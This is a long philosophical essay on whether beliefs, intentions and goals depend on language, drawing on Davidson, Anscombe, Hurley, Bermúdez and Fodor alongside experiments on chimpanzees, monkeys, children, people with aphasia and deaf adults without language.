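Donald Davidson concluded that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have beliefs. He also held that desires and intentions depend on beliefs, so on his view a creature that does not interpret speech cannot have those either.

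Davidson supports the first premise by arguing that believing something requires understanding that one could be wrong. Suppose a man thinks he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. He is surprised, and on Davidson's account surprise involves noticing that his earlier belief was false. To notice this, he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false regardless of what the believer thinks.

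The second premise rests on how people understand each other. Suppose a woman standing in a dry street hears somebody say "It's raining." She can conclude that he is mistaken or that he means something else by these words. To choose between the two, she has to distinguish what he takes to be true from what is true. Davidson argues that we need the idea of belief to fit what people hold true to a public standard, and that the idea would make no sense outside this task. He allows that speakers can have thoughts they cannot put into words, so he isn't claiming that every thought is silent speech.

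The first premise is the weaker of the two. Suppose the cat yowls from the maple and the dog runs over to it. Some state in the dog wrongly represented the cat as being in the oak, and that state has now changed. Davidson would say that the state has only changed, and that the dog has not realized it was wrong. That may well be true, but it does not explain why a creature must understand error to be in error. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls his defence of both premises "overly compressed and unconvincing".

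Young children are a problem for the argument too. In an experiment that Hurley describes, one adult hides a reward in one of two boxes while a second adult watches. The child can't see which box it is. The second adult leaves, the first swaps the boxes in front of the child, and the second returns and sincerely points to the wrong box. Children over five choose the other box, because they realize that the second adult has a false belief, while most children under four choose the box the adult points to. If having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and having that concept means passing tests like this, then a three-year-old who fails them doesn't believe that there are any biscuits, even when asking for one.

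A defender of Davidson could settle for a less demanding concept of belief, but then speech may not be necessary. Chimpanzees fail the box test, but a low-ranking chimpanzee competing for food is more likely to go for food that its dominant rival has not seen anyone hide. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films of a man searching for something that had moved while he was away, and the apes tended to look first at the place where he would wrongly expect it to be. Researchers still disagree about whether the apes understood what he believed or only knew that people search where they last saw things. The philosopher Adina Roskies considered several readings of "concept of belief" and concluded that no single reading makes all of Davidson's premises true. They are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between premises, and then the conclusion does not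 follow.

Davidson also argued that thought requires interaction with another creature. If one person points and asks "What's that?" and another answers "A cormorant", both are responding to the same bird, and each can correct the other. With only one creature, he thought, nothing would determine whether it was responding to the bird or to something nearer, such as the pattern of light on its eyes. Martin Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, replies that this shows at most that a thinker must be *able* to take part in such exchanges, and that a second creature does not remove the ambiguity.

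Davidson denies goals to the dog because it cannot talk, but he would not grant them to a machine just because it produced sentences. Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that, for him, a computer's answers could mean something only if it had a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects in the world. Its program may contain representations of ends or strategies, but without that history, he says, "the system can't be interpreted as having the information, ends or strategies".

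### The cat that stalks and the dog that fears tomorrow

The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire applied a similar idea to intentions. In *Thought and Action* (1959), he argued that it makes no sense to attribute an intention to an animal that cannot announce, to itself or anyone else, what it is going to do. He meant that such an animal has no intentions, not just that nobody could discover them.

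Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested the opposite in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what the natural expression of an intention is, and tells the reader to look at a cat stalking a bird. G. E. M. Anscombe thought this was a mistake. In *Intention* (1957) she writes that one might as well call a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop. In her view, people express intentions, unlike emotions, only by convention, in words or in gestures with an agreed meaning.

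Yet Anscombe allows that the cat has an intention. The cat sees the bird and creeps forward with its eyes fixed on it, and we know what it will do if it catches the bird. She thinks this is enough for us to explain the creeping by saying that the cat is after the bird. Hampshire needs the premise that whoever has an intention can express it, and Anscombe's discussion shows that one can reject that premise while agreeing with him that the cat can't express an intention. He is right that people differ from the cat here. The woman with the watering can is able to say on Monday that she will go round on Thursday, before anything she does shows it, whereas the cat's intention shows only once it has begun stalking.

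Wittgenstein remarks that people say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow. A dog can show fear by cowering, but no way of cowering would show that it fears a beating tomorrow. On Glock's reading, Wittgenstein allows animals the simple beliefs, desires and intentions that they can express without language, whereas Davidson requires linguistic behaviour for even the simplest belief.

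An advantage of Wittgenstein's position is that experiments can move the boundary between the expectations we can attribute to animals without language and those we can't. The scrub-jays that stored nuts in the room where they got no breakfast may have been expecting something about the next morning, which a dog could not show by cowering. It is much harder to think of anything a jay could do to show that it expected something in three weeks' time, or on a Thursday, unless it had some way of keeping count.

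### Having a reason and giving one

Dogs scratch at doors to get people to let them out. The philosopher Anthony Kenny accepted that an animal does one thing *in order to* do another, but in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) he denied that it thereby acts for a reason, because it cannot give one. John McDowell drew a related distinction in *Mind and World* (1994), using Wilfrid Sellars's phrase "the space of reasons" for the ways in which one thing can justify another and not merely cause it. McDowell thinks human beings enter this space when they learn a language and grow up in a culture. He can accept that danger gives an animal reason to run away and that the animal responds to the danger. But in his view the animal does not respond to the danger *as* a reason, because it cannot hold back from running and ask whether it ought to run.

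Some lingualists go further and deny that animals act. Many philosophers, including Davidson, take an action to be something an agent does because of a belief and a desire. If animals have neither, they never act. Ralf Stoecker accepts this conclusion in *Why Animals Can't Act* (2009). On this view, the cat's body moves in a complicated way toward the bird, but strictly speaking the cat does not do anything.

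Helen Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, thinks this argument puts belief and agency in the wrong order. She cites evidence that infants have a basic concept of an agent well before they have concepts such as belief, and argues that we are not free to define agency as we like. If she is right, we should not make belief part of the definition of action and then use that definition to exclude cats. But children's early concepts can be too broad. Infants also treat a circle moving on a screen as if it were trying to get somewhere, and we don't conclude from this that the circle is an agent.

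In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), Glock replies to Kenny and McDowell by separating the ability to act for a reason from the ability to reflect on one. He also argues that reasons are facts, not states of mind. A man who takes an umbrella would normally say that his reason is the rain, not his belief that it is raining, because the rain makes the umbrella worth carrying. If reasons are facts, an animal can act on them without having anything like a sentence in its head.

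Malcolm's dog is an awkward case for this view because the cat is not in the oak, so there is no such fact to be the dog's reason. Glock allows for error by saying that an agent, A, acts in the light of facts "as A sees them". But how the dog sees the facts is a matter of what it believes, which is what lingualists and their opponents were already arguing about.

The German philosopher Geert Keil makes a similar objection in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*. He takes an example from Davidson. If you step on my toes, that neither explains nor justifies my stepping on yours unless I believe that you did it. Keil thinks that once Glock adds "as A sees them", his theory hardly differs from the older one, in which reasons are what the agent believes and wants. Keil also argues that a fact becomes a reason only when someone adopts it as counting for or against an action. In his view,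 this is quite different from behaving in a way that sensible observers would approve of, given the facts. He thinks that animals cannot adopt facts as reasons because they take no part in giving and asking for reasons.

Keil is right about the umbrella, but his contrast doesn't cover the rats. A rat that presses less for a food it now associates with illness is using what it knows about both the food and the lever, so it is doing more than behaving in a way that observers approve of. But it doesn't consider whether feeling ill is a good enough reason to stop. Whether to call this acting for a reason is partly a choice of words, and Keil doubts that anyone has explained what separates a very large difference of degree from a difference in kind. Giving reasons needs language, but combining information about an outcome with information about how to get it does not, and this difference is what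 matters for the argument about purpose.

### Hurley's islands

Hurley imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C. Though it has never seen A and C together, it treats A as higher in rank than C, and uses this to decide whom to avoid and whom to befriend. The same monkey might be unable to work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third. Hurley does not insist that real monkeys are like this, but she argues that such a monkey would have reasons of its own in one kind of situation that it could not carry over to another. She calls the areas in which it can reason this way "islands of practical rationality".

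People, too, can reason well in one context and fail at a problem of the same form in another. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule to be checked is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The cards to turn over are D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Between 90 and 95 per cent of people get this wrong, including people with training in logic. They do far better with a rule about who is entitled to a benefit, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen". But someone can explain to them in words why the two puzzles have the same form.

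One of Hurley's two conditions for an animal's reasons to be its own is what she calls holism. What the animal does must depend on its ends and its information together, so that it can pursue the same end by different means and use the same means for different ends. A rat meets this condition when it swims to its food after its maze is flooded, or when it uses what it knows of a maze to find food when hungry and water when thirsty. General concepts would require much more. A creature that had them could break the thought that A outranks B into its parts and apply the same form of reasoning to fruit, or to anything else.

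Her other condition is that mistakes must be possible, so that doing the wrong thing in pursuit of one goal differs from doing the right thing in pursuit of another. A thermostat meets the first condition in a simple way, because whether it turns on the furnace depends on both the temperature and the setting, but she thinks it fails the second. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees and hangs it next to a draughty window. It keeps the air around its sensor at 20 degrees, and the rest of the room rises to 26. The people in the room say it has got the temperature wrong. But it has kept the air by the window at 20 degrees, and nothing in the way it works determines whether its goal was to do that or to keep the whole room at 20. The owners can say which they wanted, but that standard comes from them and not from the thermostat.

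An animal differs from the thermostat in two ways that Hurley thinks matter. Its control is more complex, since it may be able to predict the results of its movements, or even simulate several before making one. It also has an evolutionary history and an environment, which help to determine what it is supposed to be doing. She does not think complexity alone is enough, because a wrong prediction somewhere in the system can be just a local glitch. She is "inclined to say" that complexity and history together are enough, but admits she has no knockdown argument.

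Evolutionary history alone also cannot settle what an organism's goal is or whether it has made a mistake. Evolution may explain why a bacterium that swims towards a sugar it cannot digest counts as malfunctioning, but on Hurley's account the bacterium is too simple for this to be a mistake of its own. Rats did not evolve to press levers, so their evolutionary history does not determine whether a rat that keeps pressing an empty lever is failing to get food or succeeding at pressing. The devaluation tests help settle this, because a rat that presses less once the food has lost its appeal was pressing for the food.

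A lingualist could object that this still doesn't give the rat a standard it can fail to meet. Hurley answers that the same difficulty arises for people. The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that a person's past behaviour fits many different rules, so it is hard to say what makes a new case a mistake under one rule and not a correct application of another. A man who reasons well about rank and badly about fruit may be misapplying a general rule, or he may be following an odd rule that covers only rank. If he tells us which rule he is following, we can ask the same question about how he uses his words. Davidson would say that other speakers provide the standard. But they are outside the man's head, just as an animal's history is outside its head, and Davidson would have to explain why other speakers can provide a standard and an animal's history can't.

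### Bermúdez on thinking about thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez credits animals with more than Hurley does in some ways, and is more definite about the limits of thought without language. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he argues that psychologists cannot explain what some animals and infants do without attributing definite beliefs and desires to them. He thinks they can even do something like logic. An animal that has learned that lions and gazelles are never at a waterhole together may see gazelles there and conclude that there is no lion. It can do this by treating presence and absence as opposites and relying on what it expects to go with what, without needing a general "not" or "if".

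Bermúdez argues that thinking *about* thoughts does require language. To ask whether one belief supports another, people have to be aware of both beliefs and see how they are connected. A mental picture, such as one of an empty waterhole, does not show which beliefs follow from which. The brain may use an inner code with the right structure, but nobody is conscious of its formulas. That leaves the sentences of a public language, which people can say to themselves, write down and examine. He concludes that without language nobody could weigh the evidence for a belief, want to have different desires, or fully understand that someone else believes something false. He therefore agrees with much of Davidson's second premise, that the concept of belief requires language, but rejects the first, that having beliefs requires the concept.

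This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if its list of candidates is complete. Some monkeys will decline a memory test when they are likely to fail it, as though they could tell how much they remember, and they do this without sentences. Bermúdez can reply that a feeling of uncertainty might guide the monkey without its thinking about any particular belief, and this seems right about the monkeys. Chimpanzees are a harder case for him. *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that chimpanzees choosing between two boxes that might hold food changed their choice when stronger evidence pointed to the other box, or when something undermined the evidence they had relied on. The researchers conclude that the animals were weighing the evidence itself. Bermúdez could still reply that a chimpanzee that learned, for instance,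 that a stone had made a box rattle might just stop expecting food there, without thinking about its earlier belief. But if the researchers are right, chimpanzees can weigh some evidence without words, and his case would have to rest on things the experiment did not test, such as wanting to have different desires.

### Goals that need words

If Bermúdez is right, goals about one's own thoughts and desires depend on language. Somebody may want to stop wanting cigarettes, or to find out whether she has been unfair to her brother. McDowell and Keil stress another aspect of the same ability, which is that people can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. What Aquinas called perfect knowledge of an end would also depend on language.

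The argument from descriptions also applies to some goals. A collector who wants the pen that Jane Austen used will turn down a perfect copy, even if she could never tell the two apart by looking. Her goal depends on a fact about the pen's past that she can pick out only because she has heard or read about it. The same is true of the goal of doing something on the third Thursday in May. For goals like these, one can agree with Davidson that only words would show, or even settle, what the goal is.

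Other goals exist only because people have practices that involve saying things, such as promising, apologising or winning an argument. One could train a dog to carry a can of water to the neighbour's plant every week, and it might find another way round if someone blocked the path. It could be trying to get the can to the plant, and might even expect a biscuit afterwards. The woman is trying to get the plant watered, and none of these arguments shows that she needs words for that. But she is also keeping her promise, which the dog can't do however reliably it brings the water.

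## Words and numerals as aids to pursuing a goal

A creature may have a goal without words and still pursue it better with them. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the goal the same and change only whether the creature can use symbols. The psychologist Sarah Boysen did this, more or less by accident, in work with chimpanzees whose goal was to get candy.

### Pointing to the smaller pile

Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to Quantity*, described a task in which two chimpanzees, Sheba and Sarah, were presented with two dishes of candy. When Sheba pointed to a dish, the experimenter gave its contents to Sarah and the contents of the other dish to Sheba, so Sheba got more candy by pointing to the dish with less. Boysen had expected this task, now called the reversed-contingency task, to be an easy first step in a study of deception, but the paper reported that neither chimpanzee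 could consistently point to the dish with less candy.

In Boysen's experiment, described in *Counting in Chimpanzees* (1993), Sheba did no better than chance in eight sessions with one candy against two. Boysen tried one against four, then one against six, for eight sessions each, and Sheba still did no better. The chimpanzees then changed places. Sarah had spent 24 sessions collecting candy because of Sheba's mistakes and had every opportunity to see how the game worked, but she did no better than Sheba.

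Boysen then replaced the candy with numerals. Sheba already knew the numerals from 0 to 8. In an earlier experiment she had gone round the laboratory, found oranges in different hiding places, and come back to pick out the numeral for the total, such as 4 for three oranges in one place and one in another. She could also do this when she found numerals instead of oranges. With numerals in place of candy, she began pointing to the smaller one on the first trial. Over nine days, with 12 trials a day, she chose correctly on 53 of 72 trials with numerals (74 per cent) and on 6 of 36 with candy (17 per cent). Her score dropped each time the candy came back.

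In those trials, one dish always held a single candy or the numeral 1, and the other held two, four or six candies or the matching numeral. If the three pairs came up equally often and her mistakes were spread evenly among them, Sheba received about 3.2 candies a trial with numerals and 1.5 with candy. She could have done well with numerals by always pointing to the 1, so Boysen tested her with pairs drawn from all the numerals she knew, and she continued to choose the smaller one.

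Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees*, tested five chimpanzees, this time each without a partner in case competition had been the problem. In 20 sessions of 16 trials with candy, the chimpanzees pointed to the smaller pile only 26 to 31 per cent of the time, according to Boysen and Hallberg in *Primate Numerical Competence*. All five improved immediately when numerals replaced the candy.

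The chimpanzees presumably wanted as much candy as they could get in both conditions, and the numerals helped them get it. Because the improvement was immediate, it seems likely that they had already learned how the task worked but could not act on this knowledge with candy in front of them. However, Boysen had earlier trained Sheba to pick the larger of two numerals, and at another time the smaller, so she had experience of pointing to the smaller numeral but probably not to the smaller pile of candy.

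### Animals that managed without numerals

Some apes can learn to point to the smaller amount of real food to get the larger. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans for 30 sessions of 16 trials. The apes chose between one raisin and four, or between none and four. On some trials they could see the raisins, and on others the raisins were hidden under lids whose colours the apes had already learned to match with the amounts. In the last ten sessions, six apes performed above chance in every condition, including those where they had to point to an empty dish to get four raisins. A chimpanzee called Sandra pointed to one visible raisin instead of four on all 40 trials, while another, Jahaga, did so on only 10.

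Monkeys can learn the task too. Murray, Kralik and Wise (2005), in *Learning to inhibit prepotent responses*, offered six rhesus monkeys a choice between one piece of peanut and four. The monkeys chose correctly on about 11 per cent of trials in the first session. All six eventually reached 90 per cent over five days, after an average of 1,087 trials, with a range from about 340 to over 2,700. They typically improved quickly to about 50 per cent, stayed there for hundreds of trials, and then improved again. Boysen's five chimpanzees had 320 trials with candy in their first 20 sessions, so they may not have had enough practice.

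Murray and colleagues did not try other amounts, and they suspect that the monkeys may have learned a rule such as "when the four are on the left, reach right", which is less general than "choose the smaller". Apes seem to generalise better. Some that had learned the task could still do it 6 to 19 months later, with many new pairs of amounts.

Other primates succeeded only after experimenters changed the rules. Japanese macaques learned to point to one raisin once pointing to four got them nothing. Squirrel monkeys and lemurs needed similar training, and could then also do the original task. Cotton-top tamarins kept reaching for the larger pile even when they got nothing for it. They learned to choose the smaller amount only when two colours stood for the amounts and choosing the larger one still earned nothing.

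### What a numeral leaves out

The numerals may have helped only because they were not food. Murray and colleagues explain the chimpanzees' success in roughly this way. The sight of a large pile of food makes a chimpanzee reach for it, but the sight of a card does not, so with cards the chimpanzee can use what it has learned. On this view, any sufficiently dull object would help, whether or not it was a symbol. The chimpanzees' early training fits this explanation. Boysen showed three of them a numeral on a screen and wanted them to point to the matching number of gumdrops, but they ignored the screen and pointed to the larger group. When she replaced the gumdrops with cards bearing one, two or three markers, they soon learned to match the numeral.

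But replacing food with something less appealing is not enough to ensure success. Boysen also tried the reversed-contingency task with piles of gravel, which the chimpanzees could exchange for candy in the usual way. Two of the five scored about midway between their results with candy and with numerals, but the group as a whole did not improve significantly. *Tokens improve capuchin performance in the reverse reward contingency task* (Addessi, 2011) reports a similar result for eight capuchin monkeys. Only one succeeded with food. None succeeded when each token stood for one piece of food, so that they had to choose between a smaller and a larger group of tokens. Five succeeded when they chose between two single tokens of different kinds, one standing for a small amount of food and the other for a larger amount.

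Six stones are not appetising, but they still look like more than one stone, whereas a numeral 6 looks no bigger than a numeral 1. So the difficulty seems to come partly from seeing a larger group. Conventional signs can avoid this because they need not resemble the amounts they stand for, and most do not. The chimpanzees still had to know what the numerals stood for to pick the smaller amount. The rival explanation is therefore right that numerals help by leaving something out, but few things other than learned signs can leave out the look of an amount and still let the animal know how much there is.

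Tests with different foods also suggest that temptation is only part of the difficulty. Sugimoto, Anderson and Kuroshima (2026), in *Retesting reverse-reward performance in capuchin monkeys after 16 years*, report that three capuchins originally did better than chance when they had to reach for a dry pellet to get a piece of apple. None of the four that started with having to reach for one piece of sweet potato to get four did better than chance. When the researchers retested the monkeys 16 years later, one succeeded with pellet and apple, and again none succeeded when the choice was between different amounts of food.

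Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees*, had chimpanzees choose between a numeral and a pile of real candy. The chimpanzees scored above chance, and about as well as they did with two numerals. A chimpanzee that always pointed to the candy would have been right only when the candy was the smaller amount. Boysen and colleagues suggest that using the numeral led the chimpanzees to think about the candy as a number too. Another possible explanation is that only one pile was in view, so there was no larger pile to reach for. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

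Signs do not always help, and how much they help depends on what the animal has learned to do with them. The coloured lids stood for amounts and looked nothing like them, yet they did not help the apes in the first ten sessions. Vlamings and colleagues think this was because the apes had just spent many sessions learning to choose the colour that went with the most raisins. With the lids on, the apes also still found a choice between none and four harder than one between one and four, so even hidden raisins seem to have tempted them somewhat.

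Young children also find the task hard. Carlson, Davis and Leach (2005), in *Less Is More*, asked 101 three- and four-year-olds to point to two candies to get five. Children did better if they were older, had better verbal ability or did well on other tests of self-control. In a second study, with 128 children, other things stood in for the candies, and the three-year-olds improved significantly. They did particularly well when a mouse stood for the small amount and an elephant for the large one. The children had only just met these stand-ins, which makes it less likely that Sheba's long training with numerals fully explains her results. But the children could talk, and the experimenter had explained the rule to them in words.

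### Speech that comes to direct action

Sheba needed somebody else to replace the candy with numerals, but a child can provide her own signs by talking. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky made this central to his account of how children gain control over their actions. Jean Piaget had noticed that young children often talk while they play without seeming to care whether anyone is listening. He thought this talk had no function and died out as children became more sociable. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later turned into silent inner speech.

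He tested this by putting obstacles in children's way. A child who wanted to draw would find that there was no paper, or that the pencil she needed was missing. Children talked to themselves almost twice as much when they met such obstacles. One child wondered where the blue pencil was, then decided aloud to use the red one and wet it so that it would look darker. This behaviour is goal-directed, and the talk seems to have helped the child find another way to the goal.

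Vygotsky also noticed that children name their drawings earlier as they get older. Small children draw something and then say what it is, slightly older ones name the picture while drawing it, and later they announce it before they start. He inferred that speech at first follows action and is later used to plan it. The announcement is close to what Bertalanffy meant by foresight of a goal, because the child names the finished picture while the paper is still blank. But the order of events doesn't show that words made the foresight possible, since a child might first become able to plan a picture and only then have a plan to announce.

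Vygotsky had read Köhler's work on apes and accepted that they, and infants who cannot yet talk, solve practical problems, so he did not think that purposes begin with speech. He thought humans were special because their speech and practical intelligence, which start separately, come together and change each other.

His colleague Alexander Luria studied the change in more detail by giving children a rubber bulb to squeeze when a light came on. When he used two lights, and told the children to squeeze for only one of them, three-year-olds often squeezed for both. Luria then had them give themselves instructions aloud. Saying "press" helped them squeeze for the right light, but when they said "don't press" for the other, they tended to squeeze harder. He concluded that at this age speech prompts children to act, whatever the words mean. At around five, children begin to act on the meaning of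 what they say, and soon afterwards they no longer need to say it aloud.

Luria's account has not held up especially well. In 1970, Miller, Shelton and Flavell tried to confirm it with children aged three to five and found that talking to themselves did not improve the children's control in the way Luria had described. Vygotsky's related idea that pretend play trains self-control is also uncertain. Berk and Meyers, in *The Role of Make-Believe Play in the Development of Executive Function*, report that a small body of research has linked pretend play with skills such as holding back a response, and that talking to oneself may be part of the connection, but they call the results inconclusive. It is hard to tell from such a link whether pretending improves self-control or children with good self-control are better at pretending.

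### Keeping the inner voice busy

Researchers can interfere directly with adults' inner speech by having them repeat a few familiar words or letters aloud while they do something else. In 2001, with Vygotsky's theory in mind, Alan Baddeley and colleagues asked people to work down lists of numbers. On some lists they only added or only subtracted, and on others they alternated between the two.

Alternating takes longer, and the extra time is the switch cost. Suppose that a list takes someone 30 seconds when every item is an addition, 34 when every item is a subtraction, and 40 when she has to alternate. The switch cost is then

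40 − (30 + 34)/2 = 8 seconds

Repeating words aloud slowed people mainly on the lists that alternated between adding and subtracting. They could still add and subtract, but they had more trouble keeping track of which to do next. In 2003 Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake found that tapping a foot did not have this effect, so doing two things at once did not fully explain the trouble. They also found that the effect shrank when the numbers had plus and minus signs beside them. The printed signs and the inner voice apparently both reminded people of a goal they already had.

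Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies of this kind in 2023. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember which task they are doing, hold back responses and remember things that are easy to name. They found less evidence that it matters for reasoning about complicated visual material or about what other people think.

Even reminders do not have to be verbal. In 2024 Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who said they had little inner speech with 47 who said they had a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but they switched between tasks just as well. Some apparently used other cues, such as tapping a different finger for each task. So the experiments that block inner speech show what people who normally rely on it lose when they suddenly have to do without it, but not that other methods would fail.

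### Planning after language has gone

A stroke or an infection can permanently take away most of a person's language. This condition, aphasia, varies a great deal, and the most informative patients are those who can barely produce or understand a sentence. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could not reliably tell who was chasing whom in a sentence such as "the man chased the lion", but who could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets. In other work, Varley and Evelina Fedorenko describe people who have lost almost all their language but can still solve logic problems, work out what someone else is thinking and find their way around.

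A 2011 study by Roel Willems, Varley and colleagues bears more directly on purpose. Four people with severe aphasia played a game with a partner who did not know where on a grid to put a token. The patient knew, but could communicate only by moving their own token. To succeed, the patient had to choose movements that the partner would understand, such as pausing at the right square. All four could do this. Their goal was to get another person to do something, and they had to invent a way to achieve it with very little language to help them.

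*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, published by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson in 2024, draws much of this evidence together. It adds that brain scans of healthy people show little activity in the areas that respond strongly to sentences when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or perform demanding tasks that require them to keep track of goals. In 2025 Hope Kean, Fedorenko and colleagues likewise reported that logical reasoning produced little activity in the language areas and that people with severe aphasia did it well.

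Other results seem to suggest that solving problems does depend on language. In 2005 Juliana Baldo and colleagues asked stroke patients to sort cards by an unstated rule that changed without warning. Patients with worse language tended to do worse, and healthy people did worse while repeating words aloud. A stroke large enough to destroy language may well damage neighbouring areas involved in control, which would explain the patients' results but not the healthy people's. The simplest explanation for all these results is that people often use inner speech for such problems but some can manage without it. One person who plans well with hardly any language is enough to show that planning doesn't require *present* use of language, however many others plan badly.

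However, the patients had all spoken normally for decades before they developed aphasia. Language might be needed to develop the ability to plan, even if it isn't needed to use it. Evidence from adults with aphasia can't rule this out.

### Adults who grew up without a language

Some deaf people could help show whether a person needs words to pursue an absent goal. A deaf child whose family and school do not sign may reach adulthood without learning any language. Susan Schaller described such a man, Ildefonso, in *A Man Without Words* (1991). He was 27 when she met him in a class for deaf adults in California. For days he only copied her signs, until he suddenly understood that the sign for "cat" stood for cats. He then wanted the sign for everything in the room, and wept. The scene closely resembles Helen Keller's at the pump, but Ildefonso was a grown man who had already crossed the border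 from Mexico and supported himself by working. It is hard to see how he could have done either without foresight of some absent goals.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks gave a much bleaker description in *Seeing Voices* (1989) of Joseph, a deaf boy of eleven who had just started school with no language. Joseph could sort and use objects, but Sacks thought he could not plan and seemed stuck in the present. The two cases are not strictly comparable. Joseph was still a child, and he had missed years of ordinary company and teaching as well as language. Schaller had to reconstruct what Ildefonso's life had been like before she knew him. Ildefonso had also exchanged mimed stories with other deaf people, including a brother, so he was not wholly without signs.

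Early language seems to help. In 2017 Matthew Hall and colleagues found that deaf children who had learned sign language from their deaf parents had no more trouble with planning and self-control than hearing children, according to parents' ratings. Earlier studies had found more trouble among deaf children, most of whom had lacked access to a full language from birth. If deafness itself were the cause, the children with signing parents should have had more trouble too. But parents' ratings are a rough measure, and children who cannot talk with their parents miss much besides language, which may also contribute to their difficulties.

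The evidence about numbers is more exact. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their families in gestures they had invented. They had jobs, earned money and had friends. When they had to show how many things they had seen, or put out the same number of objects, they could judge the number roughly but were often slightly wrong above three. Someone like this can want enough chairs for the guests and go to the next room to fetch them, but apparently finds it hard to keep *exactly nine* in mind on the way, which is easy for anyone who has a word for it.

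## Internal symbols: whether goals need a language-like form inside the agent

Someone who has no word for nine but goes to fetch nine chairs must have chairs in mind in some form. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this form had to resemble a language, even in creatures that have never learned one. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that people and many animals think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, thinking is a computational process that works on mental representations.

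Fodor started from choice. Suppose a rat can either press a lever or pull a chain. If it chooses by considering what each action would bring and which result it would prefer, it has to represent two actions it has not performed and two results that do not exist yet. Bertalanffy could agree up to this point, but Fodor thought that infants and animals also choose in this way, so the medium of representation cannot be a public language. He also reversed Langer's order by putting the representation before the word. A child learning the word "water" has to work out what it applies to, and she can't do that unless she can already represent water in some other way. On this account, Helen Keller at the pump was attaching a new sign to something she could already think about.

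This shows at most that choosing requires representations. In a 1988 paper, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that these representations are language-like because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, but it would be a strange coincidence if the mind stored each thought whole. Human goals seem to work this way too. Someone who can want any of ten objects in any of ten places has a hundred possible goals, but needs only twenty elements and a rule for combining them. A creature that stored each goal whole would need a hundred separate representations, and could have ninety-nine of them but lack the last. People clearly build their goals from reusable elements, but it is much less clear that rats do.

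### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

If rats have mental representations, it is hard to say which things lack them. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the worry that without a principled line, we would have no good reason to deny them even to paper clips. Fodor tried to draw that line in a 1986 paper on why paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, do not have mental representations. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, sets out the argument in detail.

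Some properties, such as weight, temperature and the brightness of light, figure in laws of nature. Fodor calls these nomic. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, because crumpled shirts vary so much in material, colour and shape that no law applies to them as such. A paramecium that swims towards light is responding to a nomic property, and so is a thermostat. But a man who sees a crumpled shirt may get out the iron. Since no law connects crumpled shirts with ironing, Fodor argues, something in the man must make the connection. Light from the shirt affects his eyes in lawful ways, and from the resulting states he infers that the thing in front of him is a crumpled shirt. Representing it that way leads him to iron it.

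Campbell objects that this account makes the shirt unnecessary. If the light causes certain states in the man, and those states cause him to fetch the iron, we could explain each case without mentioning that the thing was a shirt. Fodor answers that people obviously do see shirts. But then we must be able to tell whether a creature is responding to the shirt or only to physical features that happen to go with it, and Campbell thinks we could tell only if we already knew whether it had representations. Campbell also considers a machine that detects crumpled shirts most of the time. Fodor could say that it responds only to typical features of shirts, but people presumably recognise shirts by their typical features too. Software that sorts photographs of clothes now does this routinely, and Fodor's test does not clearly settle whether it responds to shirts. Silvers likewise concludes that counterexamples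 leave the argument inconclusive.

The test is also poorly suited to goals, because it concerns things in front of the creature. The rats that stopped pressing for a food they had come to dislike were responding to an absent pellet, which is better evidence of representation than recognising a shirt. Even if a creature passed such a test, that would not show that its representation had a grammar.

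### Six marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, give more specific criteria for a language-like representation. It should have separate parts, so that removing "pink" from "pink square" leaves "square" intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. The parts should also keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does when "John loves Mary" becomes "Mary loves John". Some combinations should apply a description to a thing, giving something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".

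The remaining three marks are logical elements such as "not", "and", "or" and "if"; automatic use in inference, without help from a public language; and abstract content, such as a symbol for a bottle that specifies no particular shape or colour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six marks to occur together but do not require all of them, and they allow that a mind may also use images, maps and other formats. One can rearrange the parts of a map, but moving the marker for a tree also changes the tree's represented distance from everything else, so the marker depends more on its position than "John" does.

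They think that research on perception, infants and animals supports the hypothesis. In one of the most relevant experiments, in 2019, Irene Pepperberg and colleagues hid one nut in each of two pairs of cups and then showed a grey parrot called Griffin that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair was then certain to hold a nut, while each cup in the other pair had only an even chance. Griffin usually went for the certain cup, as if reasoning "A or B, not A, so B".

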